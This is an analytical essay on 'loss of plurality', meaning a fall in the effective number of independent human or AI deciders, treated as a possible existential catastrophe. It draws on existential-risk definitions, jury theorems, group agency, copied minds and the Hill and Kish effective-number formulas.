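# Loss of Plurality and Human Extinction: Population Size and the Effective Number of Independent Deciders

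## The question, the basic terms and six test cases

Loss of plurality is a large fall, not explained by a smaller population, in the number of people, groups or systems that judge and decide independently of one another. Depopulation and human extinction, by contrast, reduce the number of people alive. A population can keep its size, health and wealth while its number of independent deciders drops towards one.

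A jury shows how the number of people can differ from the number of independent deciders. If twelve jurors each weigh the evidence and vote on their own view, the verdict rests on twelve judgements. If eleven of them have agreed beforehand to vote as the foreman votes, there are still twelve votes, but the verdict rests on one judgement, and a mistake by the foreman becomes a mistake by the whole jury. Most real juries fall somewhere in between, since their members hear the same lawyers, read the same newspapers and talk to one another. An *effective number* describes such in-between cases. It is the number of equal, fully independent units that would give the same value on a chosen measure as the actual, unequal or correlated ones. Twelve jurors who influence one another might have an effective number of four or five.

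Human extinction would reduce both the population and the effective number of independent deciders to zero. If eight billion people lived on but only one decider remained, only the second count would fall, to one. That might be a disaster because of its consequences, or because something valuable would be lost even if the consequences were good. It is also unclear whether such a loss would belong in the same class as extinction or in a lesser one.

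The idea has no settled name, and the relevant work is spread across fields that developed separately. Political philosophers have written about plurality, among them Hannah Arendt, who used the word to mean that people are equal yet each distinct. Statisticians study how much information correlated observations carry, ecologists study how many species a habitat effectively holds, and voting theorists study when a majority of fallible voters is likely to be right. Writers on AI speak of "homogenization", or of an "artificial hivemind", when language models give many users similar answers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the idea when it describes the over-homogenisation of the world as a "species-scale loss of variety", though variety there means a capacity to cope with disturbances rather than a count of deciders.

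### Headcount, decision units and plurality

*Headcount* is the number of living people, whatever their relation to one another. A general and the soldier who obeys him count as two. If minds can be copied, headcount is the number of minds.

A *decision unit* is a person, group or system that forms a judgement or makes a choice as one. Chin and colleagues use a similar notion in their account of control, where an "entity" is whatever sets goals. An entity may be a single mind or a collective that decides through a hierarchy or in some other way, and it may contain sub-entities with goals of their own. This nesting complicates counting. A court of nine judges is one unit when it issues a ruling and nine when its members deliberate. A country might be one unit in a treaty negotiation, thousands of firms, ministries and parties in its economic life, and millions of citizens in an election. Anyone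 who counts deciders therefore has to state the level and the decisions to which the count applies.

Two decision units are *independent* to the extent that one could judge or choose differently without any change in the other or in whatever steers the other. *Plurality* is the existence of many independent decision units. The units need not disagree or decide well, so a thousand people who each reach a foolish conclusion on their own have plurality.

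The definition of *loss of plurality* includes a proviso about headcount so that deaths are not counted twice. If a plague killed half of humanity and halved the number of independent deciders, the deaths would fully explain the fall in deciders, so there would be no separate loss of plurality. The definition sets no minimum size for the fall.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

The simplest definition of human extinction is biological. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines it as the disappearance of all living members of *Homo sapiens*. The paper distinguishes this from a loss of reproductive viability, so humanity is not yet extinct while a last generation that cannot have children is still alive.

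The biological definition of human extinction is clear but doesn't capture what people fear. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) gives two reasons in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. First, humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so only an early end can be a catastrophe. Second, *Homo sapiens* might give way to descendants or other successors with the same intelligence and capacity for well-being, which need not be a loss from an impartial point of view. She improves the definition to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life", but argues that even this is too narrow for the study of existential risk, because it leaves out events that people would survive but that might be about as bad.

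The two best-known definitions of existential risk include outcomes in which people survive. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined such a risk as one that would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. The second half of the definition can apply to a world full of people, but only if the damage lasts. A Nazi-style Reich that ruled the globe for a decade would be horrific, but Bostrom classes it as an endurable risk because humanity could eventually recover.

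Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", and an existential catastrophe as that destruction. He considers extinction the most obvious way it could happen. Ord sorts the possibilities by what becomes permanent: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. He then divides dystopias by who wants them. According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, none of the inhabitants want an *undesired* dystopia, some want an *enforced* one, and most or all want a *desired* one. On Ord's scheme, therefore, a world can be an existential catastrophe even if its inhabitants are content with it.

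He also uses "humanity" in a broad sense. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes a passage in which he explains that he does not mean to exclude the value of other animals, the environment, or successors to *Homo sapiens*. So if the inhabitants of some future were copied or merged minds, and no longer quite human, that alone would not settle whether humanity's potential had been lost.

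Here, an *existential catastrophe* is the extinction of humanity or the permanent and drastic destruction of its long-term potential. Whether loss of plurality could qualify depends heavily on what "potential" covers. Greaves observes that the non-extinction cases that worry analysts generally involve a massive fall in future population, welfare, or both. Her examples are a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never returns, a permanent totalitarian regime under which most people live badly, and climate change that shrinks the number of people the Earth can support. Plurality could be lost while everyone remained alive and comfortable. That loss would be an existential catastrophe only if it led to fewer or worse lives later on, or if something besides the number of people and their welfare can matter that much. Greaves allows in a footnote that the second is possible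 in principle.

Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature human extinction, or worse. This benchmark is open to dispute, since some philosophers doubt that premature extinction would be that bad. It plausibly would be on a totalist view, which adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, but it is less clear what follows on views that tie value to effects on particular people. Greaves also points out that someone judging a global takeover shortly after it happened could not be certain that it would last, and so could not be certain that it was a catastrophe in the sense of an actual loss of most of the future's value. This does not lead her to reject the definition, because an action that makes a lasting takeover less likely would in general still count as reducing existential risk. It would be just as uncertain whether a merger of minds,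 or a universal habit of deferring to one source, would last.

### Six test cases

Six imagined worlds pull headcount and plurality apart in different ways. Each starts from a population of eight billion, close to today's.

| Case | The world | Headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered survivors | 10,000 people live in 50 settlements that have no contact with one another | Down from eight billion to 10,000 |
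| Shared adviser | Eight billion people follow one AI system's advice on every important matter | Unchanged |
| Single ruler | Eight billion people obey one person while privately disagreeing | Unchanged |
| Merged mind | Eight billion bodies have one mind between them | Eight billion bodies; the number of people is open to dispute |
| Free agreement | Eight billion people think separately and reach the same view | Unchanged |
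| Copies | One mind exists in eight billion duplicates | Eight billion, if each duplicate counts as a mind |

In *Scattered survivors*, one person in 800,000 is left, and the average settlement has 200 inhabitants. If each settlement decides its affairs collectively, the world has 50 decision units; if each inhabitant counts separately, it has up to 10,000. Either figure is far below what came before, but the deaths seem to explain the fall, and no settlement can command, persuade or imitate another. Plurality therefore seems to have survived rather well, given how many people died. However, the survivors or their grandparents had the same schooling and many of the same beliefs before the collapse, so their decisions may be less independent than the lack of contact suggests.

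In *Shared adviser*, everyone is alive and nobody compels anybody, but all eight billion people consult the same system on every important matter. There may be fewer independent deciders than among the 10,000. A flaw in that system would affect everyone at once, which suggests that plurality has fallen close to one. *What happens when everyone asks the same consultant?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a milder version that already exists: millions of people take personal questions to the same handful of language models, which now do work that many different consultants once did.

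There are two reasons to doubt that number. People could, in principle, stop asking, and they may still choose their own ends. Chin and colleagues distinguish the entity that sets goals from the system it uses to reach them. By that distinction, eight billion people who decide what they want and ask the adviser only how to get it might still be eight billion entities sharing one tool. This objection is much weaker if the adviser also shapes what they want. Variety in people's lives would not show that there are many deciders, because a single adviser that tailored its answers could send one person to sea and another to law school.

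In *Single ruler*, eight billion people still form their own opinions, and most of them think the ruler is wrong, but only the ruler's choice takes effect on anything the ruler decides to command. Counting judgements therefore gives eight billion, while counting effective choices gives one. The definition of a decision unit includes both judgement and choice but doesn't specify which count should prevail. Because the disagreement is private, an outside observer might not see it.

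*Merged mind* has a fictional counterpart in *Pluribus*, an American television series created by Vince Gilligan that began in 2025. Astronomers find that a radio signal from space encodes a viral RNA sequence, and the virus made from it infects nearly everyone on Earth. After this "Joining", billions of people "think and feel as one entity", according to the SF Encyclopedia's entry on the series. The joined are peaceful, cannot lie, and will not even pick fruit that has not already fallen. They form a *hivemind*, a group whose members are so closely linked that the group, rather than the member, is the agent. The main character, Carol, is a novelist who is immune to the virus. When she flies into a rage, her anger causes a seizure throughout the hivemind, and many of its members die.

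The series is a less pure case than the one in the table. According to the SF Encyclopedia, 886 million people die in the Joining and thirteen people worldwide are immune, so headcount falls by roughly a tenth. If the hivemind, with its billions of bodies, is one decision unit, then it and the thirteen immune people make fourteen. In the test case nobody dies and nobody stays outside, so the number of units seems to be exactly one. It is less clear what happens to headcount. On the biological definition there has been no extinction, since every member of *Homo sapiens* is still alive. Someone who thinks that a person must have a mind of his or her own could reply that eight billion people no longer exist, although their bodies do. A mind of that size may also be less unified than it claims, since even a single human being can have conflicting inclinations.

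The minds in *Copies* are just as uniform, but they are not linked, so no copy obeys another or hears another's thoughts. At the moment of duplication they would all give the same answer to the same question, so polling all eight billion would reveal no more than interviewing one. Each copy then sees and remembers different things, and they begin to diverge, perhaps slowly. Plurality seems to start near one and grow, though someone might say it was eight billion from the start because the copies were never linked.

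*Free agreement* looks from outside like a loss of plurality but seems not to be one. Eight billion people who separately check whether 17 is a prime number will all conclude that it is, because each has done the arithmetic without copying anyone. A record of final opinions would show eight billion identical answers, as it might in *Shared adviser*. To tell the two cases apart, an observer would have to know what people would have concluded under other conditions, such as if the adviser had made an error or if one person had come across an argument that the others had not.

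## What makes one decider independent of another

The six cases are hard to score partly because "plurality" can refer to several quantities. It can mean the number of independent judgements (people or groups who make up their own minds), the number of independent holders of power (those who can put a choice into effect without anyone else's permission), or the number of distinct sets of values and ways of life.

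In *Single ruler*, eight billion people may form independent judgements, but only the ruler holds independent power. The number of ways of life depends on how much the ruler chooses to control. A ruler interested only in taxes and the army might leave thousands of languages and religions alone.

*Shared adviser* has roughly the reverse pattern: power remains widely spread, but the judgements nearly all come from one place.

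| Case | Independent judgements | Independent holders of power | Sets of values or ways of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered survivors | Up to 10,000 | 50, if settlements decide collectively | Few at first, because of a common upbringing |
| Shared adviser | Close to one | Up to eight billion | Anywhere from one to many |
| Single ruler | Up to eight billion | One | Many in private; in public, as many as the ruler allows |
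| Merged mind | One | One | One |
| Free agreement | Eight billion | Eight billion | One on the matter agreed, perhaps many otherwise |
| Copies | Close to one at first | Up to eight billion, if nobody commands the copies | One at first |

Plurality means the existence of many independent decision units. It covers the first two counts, since a decision unit either judges or chooses. Variety of values is at most a sign of plurality, since monks of one order can share a way of life and still think for themselves.

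It probably matters which count has fallen. If the ruler died, eight billion people with their own opinions could start acting on them the next day. If the adviser broke down, people would still be free to act but might have little practice in deciding.

### Agreement and dependence

Because independence concerns what people could have decided, a list of the answers they actually gave cannot settle whether they were independent.

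If the adviser in *Shared adviser* mistakenly concluded that 17 is divisible by 3, eight billion people would repeat the error, whereas the same mistake by one woman in *Free agreement* would not change anyone else's answer.

One-way influence is enough to make deciders less independent. If eleven jurors copy the foreman, the jury has only one decider, even if the foreman pays no attention to them.

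Facts that could have been different complicate the test. Suppose eight billion people look up separately and see a full moon. Had the moon been a crescent, they would all have noticed, so one change would have changed every answer. That hardly makes them dependent, because the change was in the fact they were judging. An adviser's answer, however, can change while the fact stays the same. An exact account of independence has to separate answers that change together because they follow the facts from answers that change together for some other reason.

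### Shared facts and other common causes

Jury theorems, beginning with Condorcet's, describe when a majority of fallible voters is likely to be right. In their paper on these theorems, *Independent Opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish causal dependence, in which one opinion affects another, from probabilistic dependence, in which opinions are correlated. Two opinions can be correlated even if neither affects the other, when something else has influenced both.

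The simplest statistical condition is *unconditional independence*, which means that learning one person's opinion gives no information about anyone else's. Competent jurors usually fail to meet it. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all defendants are guilty and that each juror, working alone, reaches the right verdict 80% of the time. Before anyone votes, the chance that the second juror will vote to convict is 50%. If the first juror votes to convict, the defendant is probably guilty, and the chance that the second will do the same rises to 68%. Their votes are correlated, even though they have not spoken to each other, because both respond to what the defendant did.

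*State-conditional independence* removes this effect by holding the facts fixed. Among guilty defendants, the second juror votes to convict 80% of the time regardless of how the first juror voted. Classical versions of Condorcet's theorem usually assume this condition.

Independence fails as soon as anything besides the facts influences several people. Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of jurors who see more good in the defendant on sunny days. Suppose that each juror votes to convict a guilty defendant 90% of the time on dull days and 70% on sunny days, and that dull and sunny days are equally common. The average is still 80%. But one juror's vote to convict is evidence that the day is dull, which raises the chance that a second juror will also convict to about 81%. The two jurors are still very nearly independent. If the second juror copied the first, that chance would be 100%,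 and the second juror would not be independent at all.

Dietrich and Spiekermann next hold fixed every common cause of the jurors' opinions, including the weather, the room temperature and any evidence that all the jurors saw. This leaves only private causes, such as how well each juror slept. They call independence given these common causes *common-cause-conditional independence*, and prove that it holds whenever no opinion affects another and the probabilities fit the network of causes. They consider it perhaps the easiest of their conditions to justify.

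However, common-cause-conditional independence is too easy to satisfy to be a good way of counting deciders. Eight billion people who always repeat one adviser's answer satisfy it, because once the advice is fixed, so is every answer, and one follower's answer reveals nothing further about another's. Yet all of them would make the same mistake. Dietrich and Spiekermann use the condition to study when crowds are likely to be right, not to count deciders. It concerns whether the differences that remain between people once the common causes are fixed are related, whereas the number of independent deciders depends on how much room for difference remains. The adviser's followers have no such room while they follow, unlike jurors on a sunny day, who can each still vote either way.

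Even holding the facts fixed can make independent deciders look dependent. Dietrich and Spiekermann imagine two agents who each watch one of two suspects. A conspiratorial meeting will take place if and only if both suspects leave home at noon. Each agent sees only his own suspect and forms an opinion about whether the meeting will happen. If nothing links the suspects' movements, the two opinions are unconditionally independent. But suppose an analyst knows that no meeting took place and then learns that the first agent expected one. The first suspect must have left home, so the second must have stayed in, and the second agent presumably expected no meeting. The analyst has inferred one opinion from the other, although neither agent influenced the other and no common cause influenced both. The agents still count as two deciders under the definition used here.

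### When a group counts as one

So far each juror has been one unit, but a jury also returns a verdict as a body. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Christian List, gives three conditions for being an agent. An agent has something like beliefs, which represent how things are; it has something like desires, which represent how it would like things to be; and it can act on its surroundings to pursue those desires in light of those beliefs. List thinks firms, courts, universities and states can meet these conditions, as can people and animals.

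List takes this literally because the best social-scientific explanations depend on it. Economists explain what a firm does by treating it as a rational actor, and scholars of international relations modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as players in a game. List argues that if nobody can make sense of a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, that is a provisional reason to think it is one. Pedestrians who happen to be on the same street fail this test, since treating them as one agent would explain nothing. Workers on strike also fail it because, although they act together, the individual workers remain the agents.

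A group agent can also reach conclusions that a poll of its members would not predict. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. He is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did he break it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
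| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. To avoid this, the judges might vote only on the first two questions and let the answer on liability follow. The court would then hold the defendant liable, although two of its three members think he is not. If the second judge came to doubt that the contract was valid, the majority would deny that there was a contract, and the court would clear the defendant even though no judge had changed their view on liability. List and his fellow philosopher Philip Pettit make the general point in *Group agency and supervenience* that if a group is to be rational, its judgement on a proposition cannot generally be a function of its members' judgements on that same proposition.

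This doesn't make the court a fourth decider alongside the three judges. List and Pettit also hold that a group's capacity to act as an agent must "supervene" on what its members contribute, which means that the group cannot change unless something in those contributions changes. List's *Group agency and social ontology* describes the foundations of group agency as "individualistic". If the procedure and all three judges' votes on every question stay the same, the verdict must too. The court is therefore not independent of its members taken together, and counting its ruling as a fourth opinion would count their judgements twice.

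Group agency also doesn't show that the members depend on one another. List points out that members of a group agent can disagree deeply and continually. For example, a court whose judges quarrel over every case is one agent with several independent members. People's opinions can also be heavily dependent without the people forming an agent, as when millions take their opinions from one newspaper.

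There is no sharp line between a group agent and a collection of people. In *In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, Danaher and Petersen describe "rational unity", the sharing of beliefs, desires, intentions and deliberation, as a matter of degree that depends on how much a group's members share and for how long. By their account, intimate partners can maintain a joint agency for long periods despite occasional conflicts, but discord within a state often makes it implausible to call the whole state one agent.

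### Copied minds

Copying could produce a large population whose members, unlike those of courts and firms, were never different. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers emulations, which are software models that mimic human brains closely enough to do almost any mental work. He argues that competition would favour *superorganisms*, groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. A member might agree to work for an hour at peak alertness and then be deleted so that a fresh copy could take over the hardware, whereas an emulation that cared about its own survival would rather escape.

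In the test case *Copies*, plurality can grow as the copies gradually diverge. Shulman describes a way to prevent this by replacing each copy, after a short period of work, with a new copy of the same saved state, which has the same loyalties. A government could make billions of copies of one saved state and use them as its army, bureaucracy and police, perhaps with one copy to watch each of the other residents. Shulman notes that such a force could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or a permanent totalitarian regime.

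Such a police force would have billions of minds, one set of values and one holder of power. The number of independent judgements would depend on the question. Two officers watching different houses could reach different conclusions because each would have information the other lacked. But when deciding whether to obey an unjust order, all the officers would start from the same character and share any flaws in it.

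Shulman's proposal for enforcing treaties fits this way of counting. Two states that distrust each other, each governed by copies from a different lineage, could form joint inspection teams with members from both, and give every inspector a separate means of raising the alarm. A team with 500 copies from each lineage would contain 1,000 minds but perhaps only two independent deciders on the question of which state to favour, and the safeguard depends on those two. All this is speculative, and Shulman calls the paper a very brief sketch. The proposal also assumes that tests could reliably reveal a mind's loyalties.

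Copies of an AI can share a character and still want different things. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, write that copying an AI with "non-indexical" goals would produce a population of identically motivated agents. A non-indexical goal, such as that a certain forest should survive, does not refer to whoever holds it, so copies with that goal could all work together. If the goal were instead "that I survive", each copy would want its own survival. A thousand copies might then compete for the same computer, and each could hold power as a rival to the others.

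The problem becomes practical in elections. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suppose that people could make exact duplicates of themselves. An election might then go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones", and they expect that constitutions would change to prevent this. For example, the creator might have to share one vote equally with the copies, so a woman who made 999 duplicates would have a thousandth of a vote, and so would each duplicate. In the later paper, Bostrom and Shulman say more generally that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either modify one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds.

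They are concerned with who gains power by copying, and they do not claim that a thousand copies make one decider. Still, a single shared vote would give about the right weight to duplicates made the day before an election. It would be less appropriate fifty years later, when the copies had lived in different countries and come to disagree about most things. A rule based only on ancestry would then count many independent deciders as one.

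### Deciders and subjects of experience

The fact that copies add few independent decisions does not imply that they matter less. Bostrom and Shulman tentatively propose that two runs of the same conscious program contain "twice as much" conscious experience as one, other things being equal. On that view, a thousand identical copies in pain would involve a thousand times as much pain as one. They might count as a thousand subjects of experience, even if they would all give the same answer to every question and so might count as only one decider.

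Shulman and Bostrom add that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the person it was copied from. This uncertainty affects the headcount more than the number of independent deciders, because the copies would judge alike at first either way.

The two counts can also differ in the other direction. None of List's three conditions for agency requires consciousness, so a company can be a decision unit without feeling anything.

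Bostrom and Shulman likewise separate moral status from political power. They hold that two minds with the same functions and the same experience have the same moral status, however each came into existence. But they accept that there can be practical reasons for the law to treat such minds differently. They suggest that a state might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to remove the incentive to make them. A copy could therefore be fully entitled to protection from suffering but have only a fraction of a vote.

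### Families, textbooks and overruled advice

Suppose four adults in one family have voted for the same party at every election for twenty years. Perhaps three of them follow the grandmother, so there is one independent decider. Perhaps they argue over dinner and then vote as agreed, which makes the family something like a small group agent. Or perhaps all four work at the same shipyard and each has concluded separately that the party will keep it open. The voting record would be the same in all three cases. An observer would learn more by seeing whether the others followed when one member changed her mind for a private reason, such as a new job in another town. Independence can also vary with the decision, since four people who vote together may still decide independently whom to marry.

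Members of a profession can also be dependent without ever having met, if they all learned from the same textbook. If 10,000 doctors studied a book that gives too high a dose for a common drug, they would all overdose their patients without copying one another. The profession is then close to one decider about the dose. It may still make thousands of independent judgements about who has the disease the drug treats, because each doctor examines different patients.

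Pooling opinions about a single patient may not help much if they rest on the same evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann mention a team of doctors whose pregnancy test gives a rare false negative. A second opinion from a colleague who reads the same result adds little, even if the colleague thinks about it honestly. The textbook's influence may weaken with time, though, because a doctor who sees patients fall ill after the usual dose gains a reason to doubt the book.

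Counting how often people disagree with an adviser can mislead us about how independent they are. Suppose Anna checks every piece of advice against her own knowledge, but has never overruled the adviser because the advice has been good. Ben rolls a ten-sided die and ignores the advice whenever it lands on 1. Ben departs from the advice about 10% of the time and Anna never does, so a statistic based only on their past answers would make Ben look more independent. But if the adviser began to make serious mistakes that Anna could recognise, she would reject them, while Ben would follow about nine in ten. The die does give Ben a little independence under the definition, since plurality does not require good decisions.

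Independence comes in degrees and depends on the kind of decision, so Anna's has limits too. She may be able to check the adviser's advice about her garden but not about her heart medicine. She is then a separate decider who happens to agree with the adviser about the garden, but she is much closer to being one of its followers on the medicine.

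## How to calculate an effective number

The effective number of deciders can fall below the headcount because a few deciders decide far more than the rest, or because deciders with equal weight tend to make the same mistakes. Ecologists and political scientists have mostly studied unequal weight, and survey statisticians have mostly studied correlation, but their formulas are closely related.

### Unequal shares

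Suppose everyone in a population follows one of four advisers, who have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the followers. One way to account for these unequal shares, instead of counting each adviser equally, is to calculate the chance that two people picked at random have the same adviser, which is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30. With n equal advisers the chance would be 1/n, so these four are as concentrated as 1/0.30, or about 3.3, equal advisers.

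This calculation belongs to a family that ecologists call Hill numbers, after M. O. Hill, who proposed them in 1973 for counting species. If p_i is the share of unit i, the Hill number of order q is

D_q = (sum of p_i^q)^(1/(1−q))

The analyst chooses q, which can be zero or any positive number. A higher q gives more weight to the large shares.

| Order | What the formula becomes | Result for shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10% |
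|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | The number of units, whatever their size | 4 |
| q = 1 | exp(−sum of p_i ln p_i) | 3.6 |
| q = 2 | 1/(sum of p_i²) | 3.3 |
| q = infinity | 1/(the largest share) | 2.5 |

At q = 1 the exponent would require dividing by zero, so the table gives the formula's limit instead. *Hill's Diversity Numbers*, a software manual page, quotes Hill's explanation that these numbers measure how many species are present in a sample "down to a certain depth among its rarities". The count includes rare species when q is low but only common ones when q is high.

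The ecologist Lou Jost explains in *Entropy and diversity* (2006) why it is worth converting other diversity indices into effective numbers. Shannon entropy, with logarithms to base two, is 3 for eight equally common species and 4 for sixteen, so the index rises by only a third although the number of species has doubled. Another common index, the Gini–Simpson, is the chance that two randomly chosen individuals belong to different species. If a population went from a hundred equal blocs of followers to ten, that index would fall only from 0.99 to 0.90, although nine-tenths of the deciders had gone. Converting the index to a Hill number shows how large the loss of plurality is, because the Hill number falls from 100 to 10 at every q.

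Political scientists call the version with q = 2 the effective number of parties. Laakso and Taagepera (1979), in *"Effective" Number of Parties*, needed a count that took size into account because they wanted to test whether having many parties makes a political system unstable. People already spoke of "two-and-a-half-party" systems, and Laakso and Taagepera suggested that Mexico might have one and a half, because one party was so much larger than the others. They calculated their number for 142 elections in 15 West European countries. Political scientists now apply the formula to both vote shares and seat shares, as Casal Bértoa does in the database page *Effective Number of Parties*, and the two results can differ for the same election.

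The effective number of parties is a good summary of how fragmented a parliament is, but it can mislead about who holds power. Suppose one party has 55% of the seats and three others have 15% each. The formula gives 2.7 effective parties, yet the largest party can pass any ordinary bill on its own.

### Correlated judgements

Hill numbers treat the units as wholly separate. If the four advisers had all learned from the same textbook, we could not tell this from each adviser's share of followers.

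The usual correction comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. Survey organisations reduce travel by interviewing several people in one neighbourhood, but neighbours resemble one another, so fifty interviews on one street yield less information than fifty spread across a country. In his foreword to *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* by Kish, Groves and Krotki (1975), Maurice Kendall derives the size of this effect from the variance of a sum, and the same steps work for judgements.

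Suppose n people each estimate some quantity. Each person's error has variance v, and the average correlation between the errors of two people is r. The variance of the sum of their errors has n variance terms, each equal to v, and n(n−1) covariance terms, which average rv. It is therefore nv + n(n−1)rv. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their mean:

v(1 + (n−1)r)/n

The mean of m fully independent people would have variance v/m. The two are equal when

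m = n/(1 + (n−1)r)

This m is the effective number. It equals n when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1. For values of r between 0 and 1, it cannot exceed 1/r, however large the population becomes. Even a correlation of 0.01 limits the effective number to 100.

| Headcount | Effective number at r = 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 99 |
| 8 billion | 100 |

The ceiling exists because each person's error has a shared part, with variance rv, and a private part, with variance (1−r)v. Averaging over more people shrinks the private part towards zero but leaves the shared part unchanged. For example, if everyone relies on the same misprinted map, asking more people who use it won't correct the error.

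A correlation that barely changes the effective number of two people can greatly reduce that of a large group. For the jurors who are more lenient on sunny days, the correlation between any two votes is only 1/16 when the defendant is guilty. Yet twelve of these jurors have an effective number of about 7, and adding more jurors could never raise it above 16.

Clemen and Winkler (1985) took the same approach to expert advice in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. According to Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (2009), the formula above gives the "equivalent number of independent experts" when all pairs of experts are equally correlated. Researchers have also applied the formula to AI systems, as Kohli (2026) does for a panel of AI judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*.

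### Choosing the right correlation

For counting deciders, r should normally be the correlation between people's errors, because the correlation between their answers can be much higher. For twelve of the jurors who are right 80% of the time and independent once the facts are fixed, the votes have a correlation of 0.36, which would give an effective number of 2.4. Their errors have a correlation of zero, which gives 12, as it should for independent jurors.

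Published correlations between experts may reflect shared knowledge as well as shared error. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell each year. The average correlation between two forecasters was 0.60. Kish's formula gives 1.6 effective forecasters, but some of the agreement presumably arose because they all saw the same real changes in sales. Broomell and Budescu also cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling, which may also mix the two.

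The formula cannot be used where nobody ever makes a mistake, as in *Free agreement*, because errors that do not vary have no defined correlation.

The correlation also depends on the question. Kendall stresses that each variable in a survey has its own loss of precision, so a single figure for the whole survey requires some way of averaging. Kish and colleagues found that correlations within clusters could differ by a factor of 100 between variables in one survey. In one of their illustrations, fifty neighbours have a correlation of 0.10 on one variable and 0.01 on another. They are worth about 8 independent respondents on the first and 34 on the second. A single effective number for humanity would likewise have to average over many kinds of decision, and would depend on which ones were included.

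### Where Kish's formula misleads

Kish's formula measures how much more precise a group's average is than one member's estimate. The result is close to the number of independent deciders, but the two can differ.

Carelessness can raise the effective number. Suppose a crowd's shared error has variance 1 and each person's private error also has variance 1. Then r is 0.5 and the effective number cannot exceed 2. If everyone becomes more careless and the private variance rises to 9, r drops to 0.1 and the ceiling rises to 10. The average of a very large crowd is no better than before, because the shared error still has variance 1. The ceiling rises because the effective number compares the crowd with a single member, who is now much less reliable. In Broomell and Budescu's model of expert judgement, too, noisier judges are less correlated with each other.

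Negatively correlated errors raise the effective number further. If two people's errors have a correlation of −0.5, the formula gives an effective number of four, because their mistakes partly cancel. That may be useful to someone who wants an accurate average. However, a juror who votes against the foreman out of spite depends on him as much as one who copies him, so the juror and the foreman do not count as four independent deciders.

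The formula also does not give the chance that a majority will be right. The effective number of sunny-day jurors never exceeds 16. Sixteen independent jurors, each 80% reliable, would fail to reach a majority to convict a guilty defendant about 7 times in 1,000. Eight billion sunny-day jurors would practically never fail, because about 70% of them vote to convict even in fine weather. The weather makes the size of their majority unpredictable but doesn't change which side wins. If fine weather instead lowered each juror's chance of convicting to 40%, the jury of eight billion would acquit on every sunny day.

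### Blocs with correlated advisers

Real populations might have both kinds of dependence. Suppose eight billion people form four equal blocs, each of which follows one adviser completely. Followers add nothing to their adviser's judgement, so there are at most four deciders. If the advisers' errors have a correlation of 0.4 with one another, the effective number is

4/(1 + 3 × 0.4) = 1.8

Recruiting more advisers of the same kind would not raise the effective number much. Even a thousand of them, with equal followings and the same correlation, would be equivalent to fewer than 2.5 independent advisers.

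If the blocs have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the variance of the population's average judgement is 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.58 times that of one adviser. The effective number is 1/0.58, or 1.7. The unequal shares reduce the effective number only slightly here, because the correlation had already removed most of the independence.

Kish suggested a quicker method in 1987, which multiplies a correction for unequal weights by a correction for correlation. For these four advisers the corrections are 1.2 and 2.2, and dividing 4 by their product gives 1.5 instead of 1.7. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999), in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, showed why the quicker method gives a lower number. Under their model, when clusters are of equal size, it either overstates the loss of precision or gets it exactly right. This error is safe for a survey planner because it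 leads to a larger sample, but someone measuring plurality might conclude that more had been lost than really had.

Another formula, which corrects only for unequal weights, also bears Kish's name. According to Q Research Software's *Kish's Effective Sample Size Formula*, it is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10 this gives 10,000/3,000, or 3.3, the same as the Hill number at q = 2. "Kish's effective sample size" can therefore refer to a correction for correlation or for unequal weights, so it helps to check which is meant.

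### When a third of humanity forms one bloc

The choice of q made little difference with four advisers, whose effective number ranged from 4 to 2.5, but it can matter enormously in a large population. Suppose a third of eight billion people act as one bloc, while everyone else decides independently.

| Order | Calculation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 5.3 billion individuals plus one bloc | 5.3 billion |
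| q = 1 | 3^(1/3) × (8 billion)^(2/3) | 5.8 million |
| q = 2 | 1/((1/3)² + a negligible amount) | 9 |
| q = infinity | 1/(1/3) | 3 |

All four answers are correct. They differ because each describes a different feature of the same population.

The figure of 5.3 billion is the number of separate sources from which a new idea or an objection could come. It is the right figure for judging whether anyone is left to notice a mistake. It is nearly useless for measuring concentration, because a bloc counts as one whether it has two members or two billion. If all but a thousand people joined the bloc, the figure would be 1,001, which would not show that the thousand were a tiny minority.

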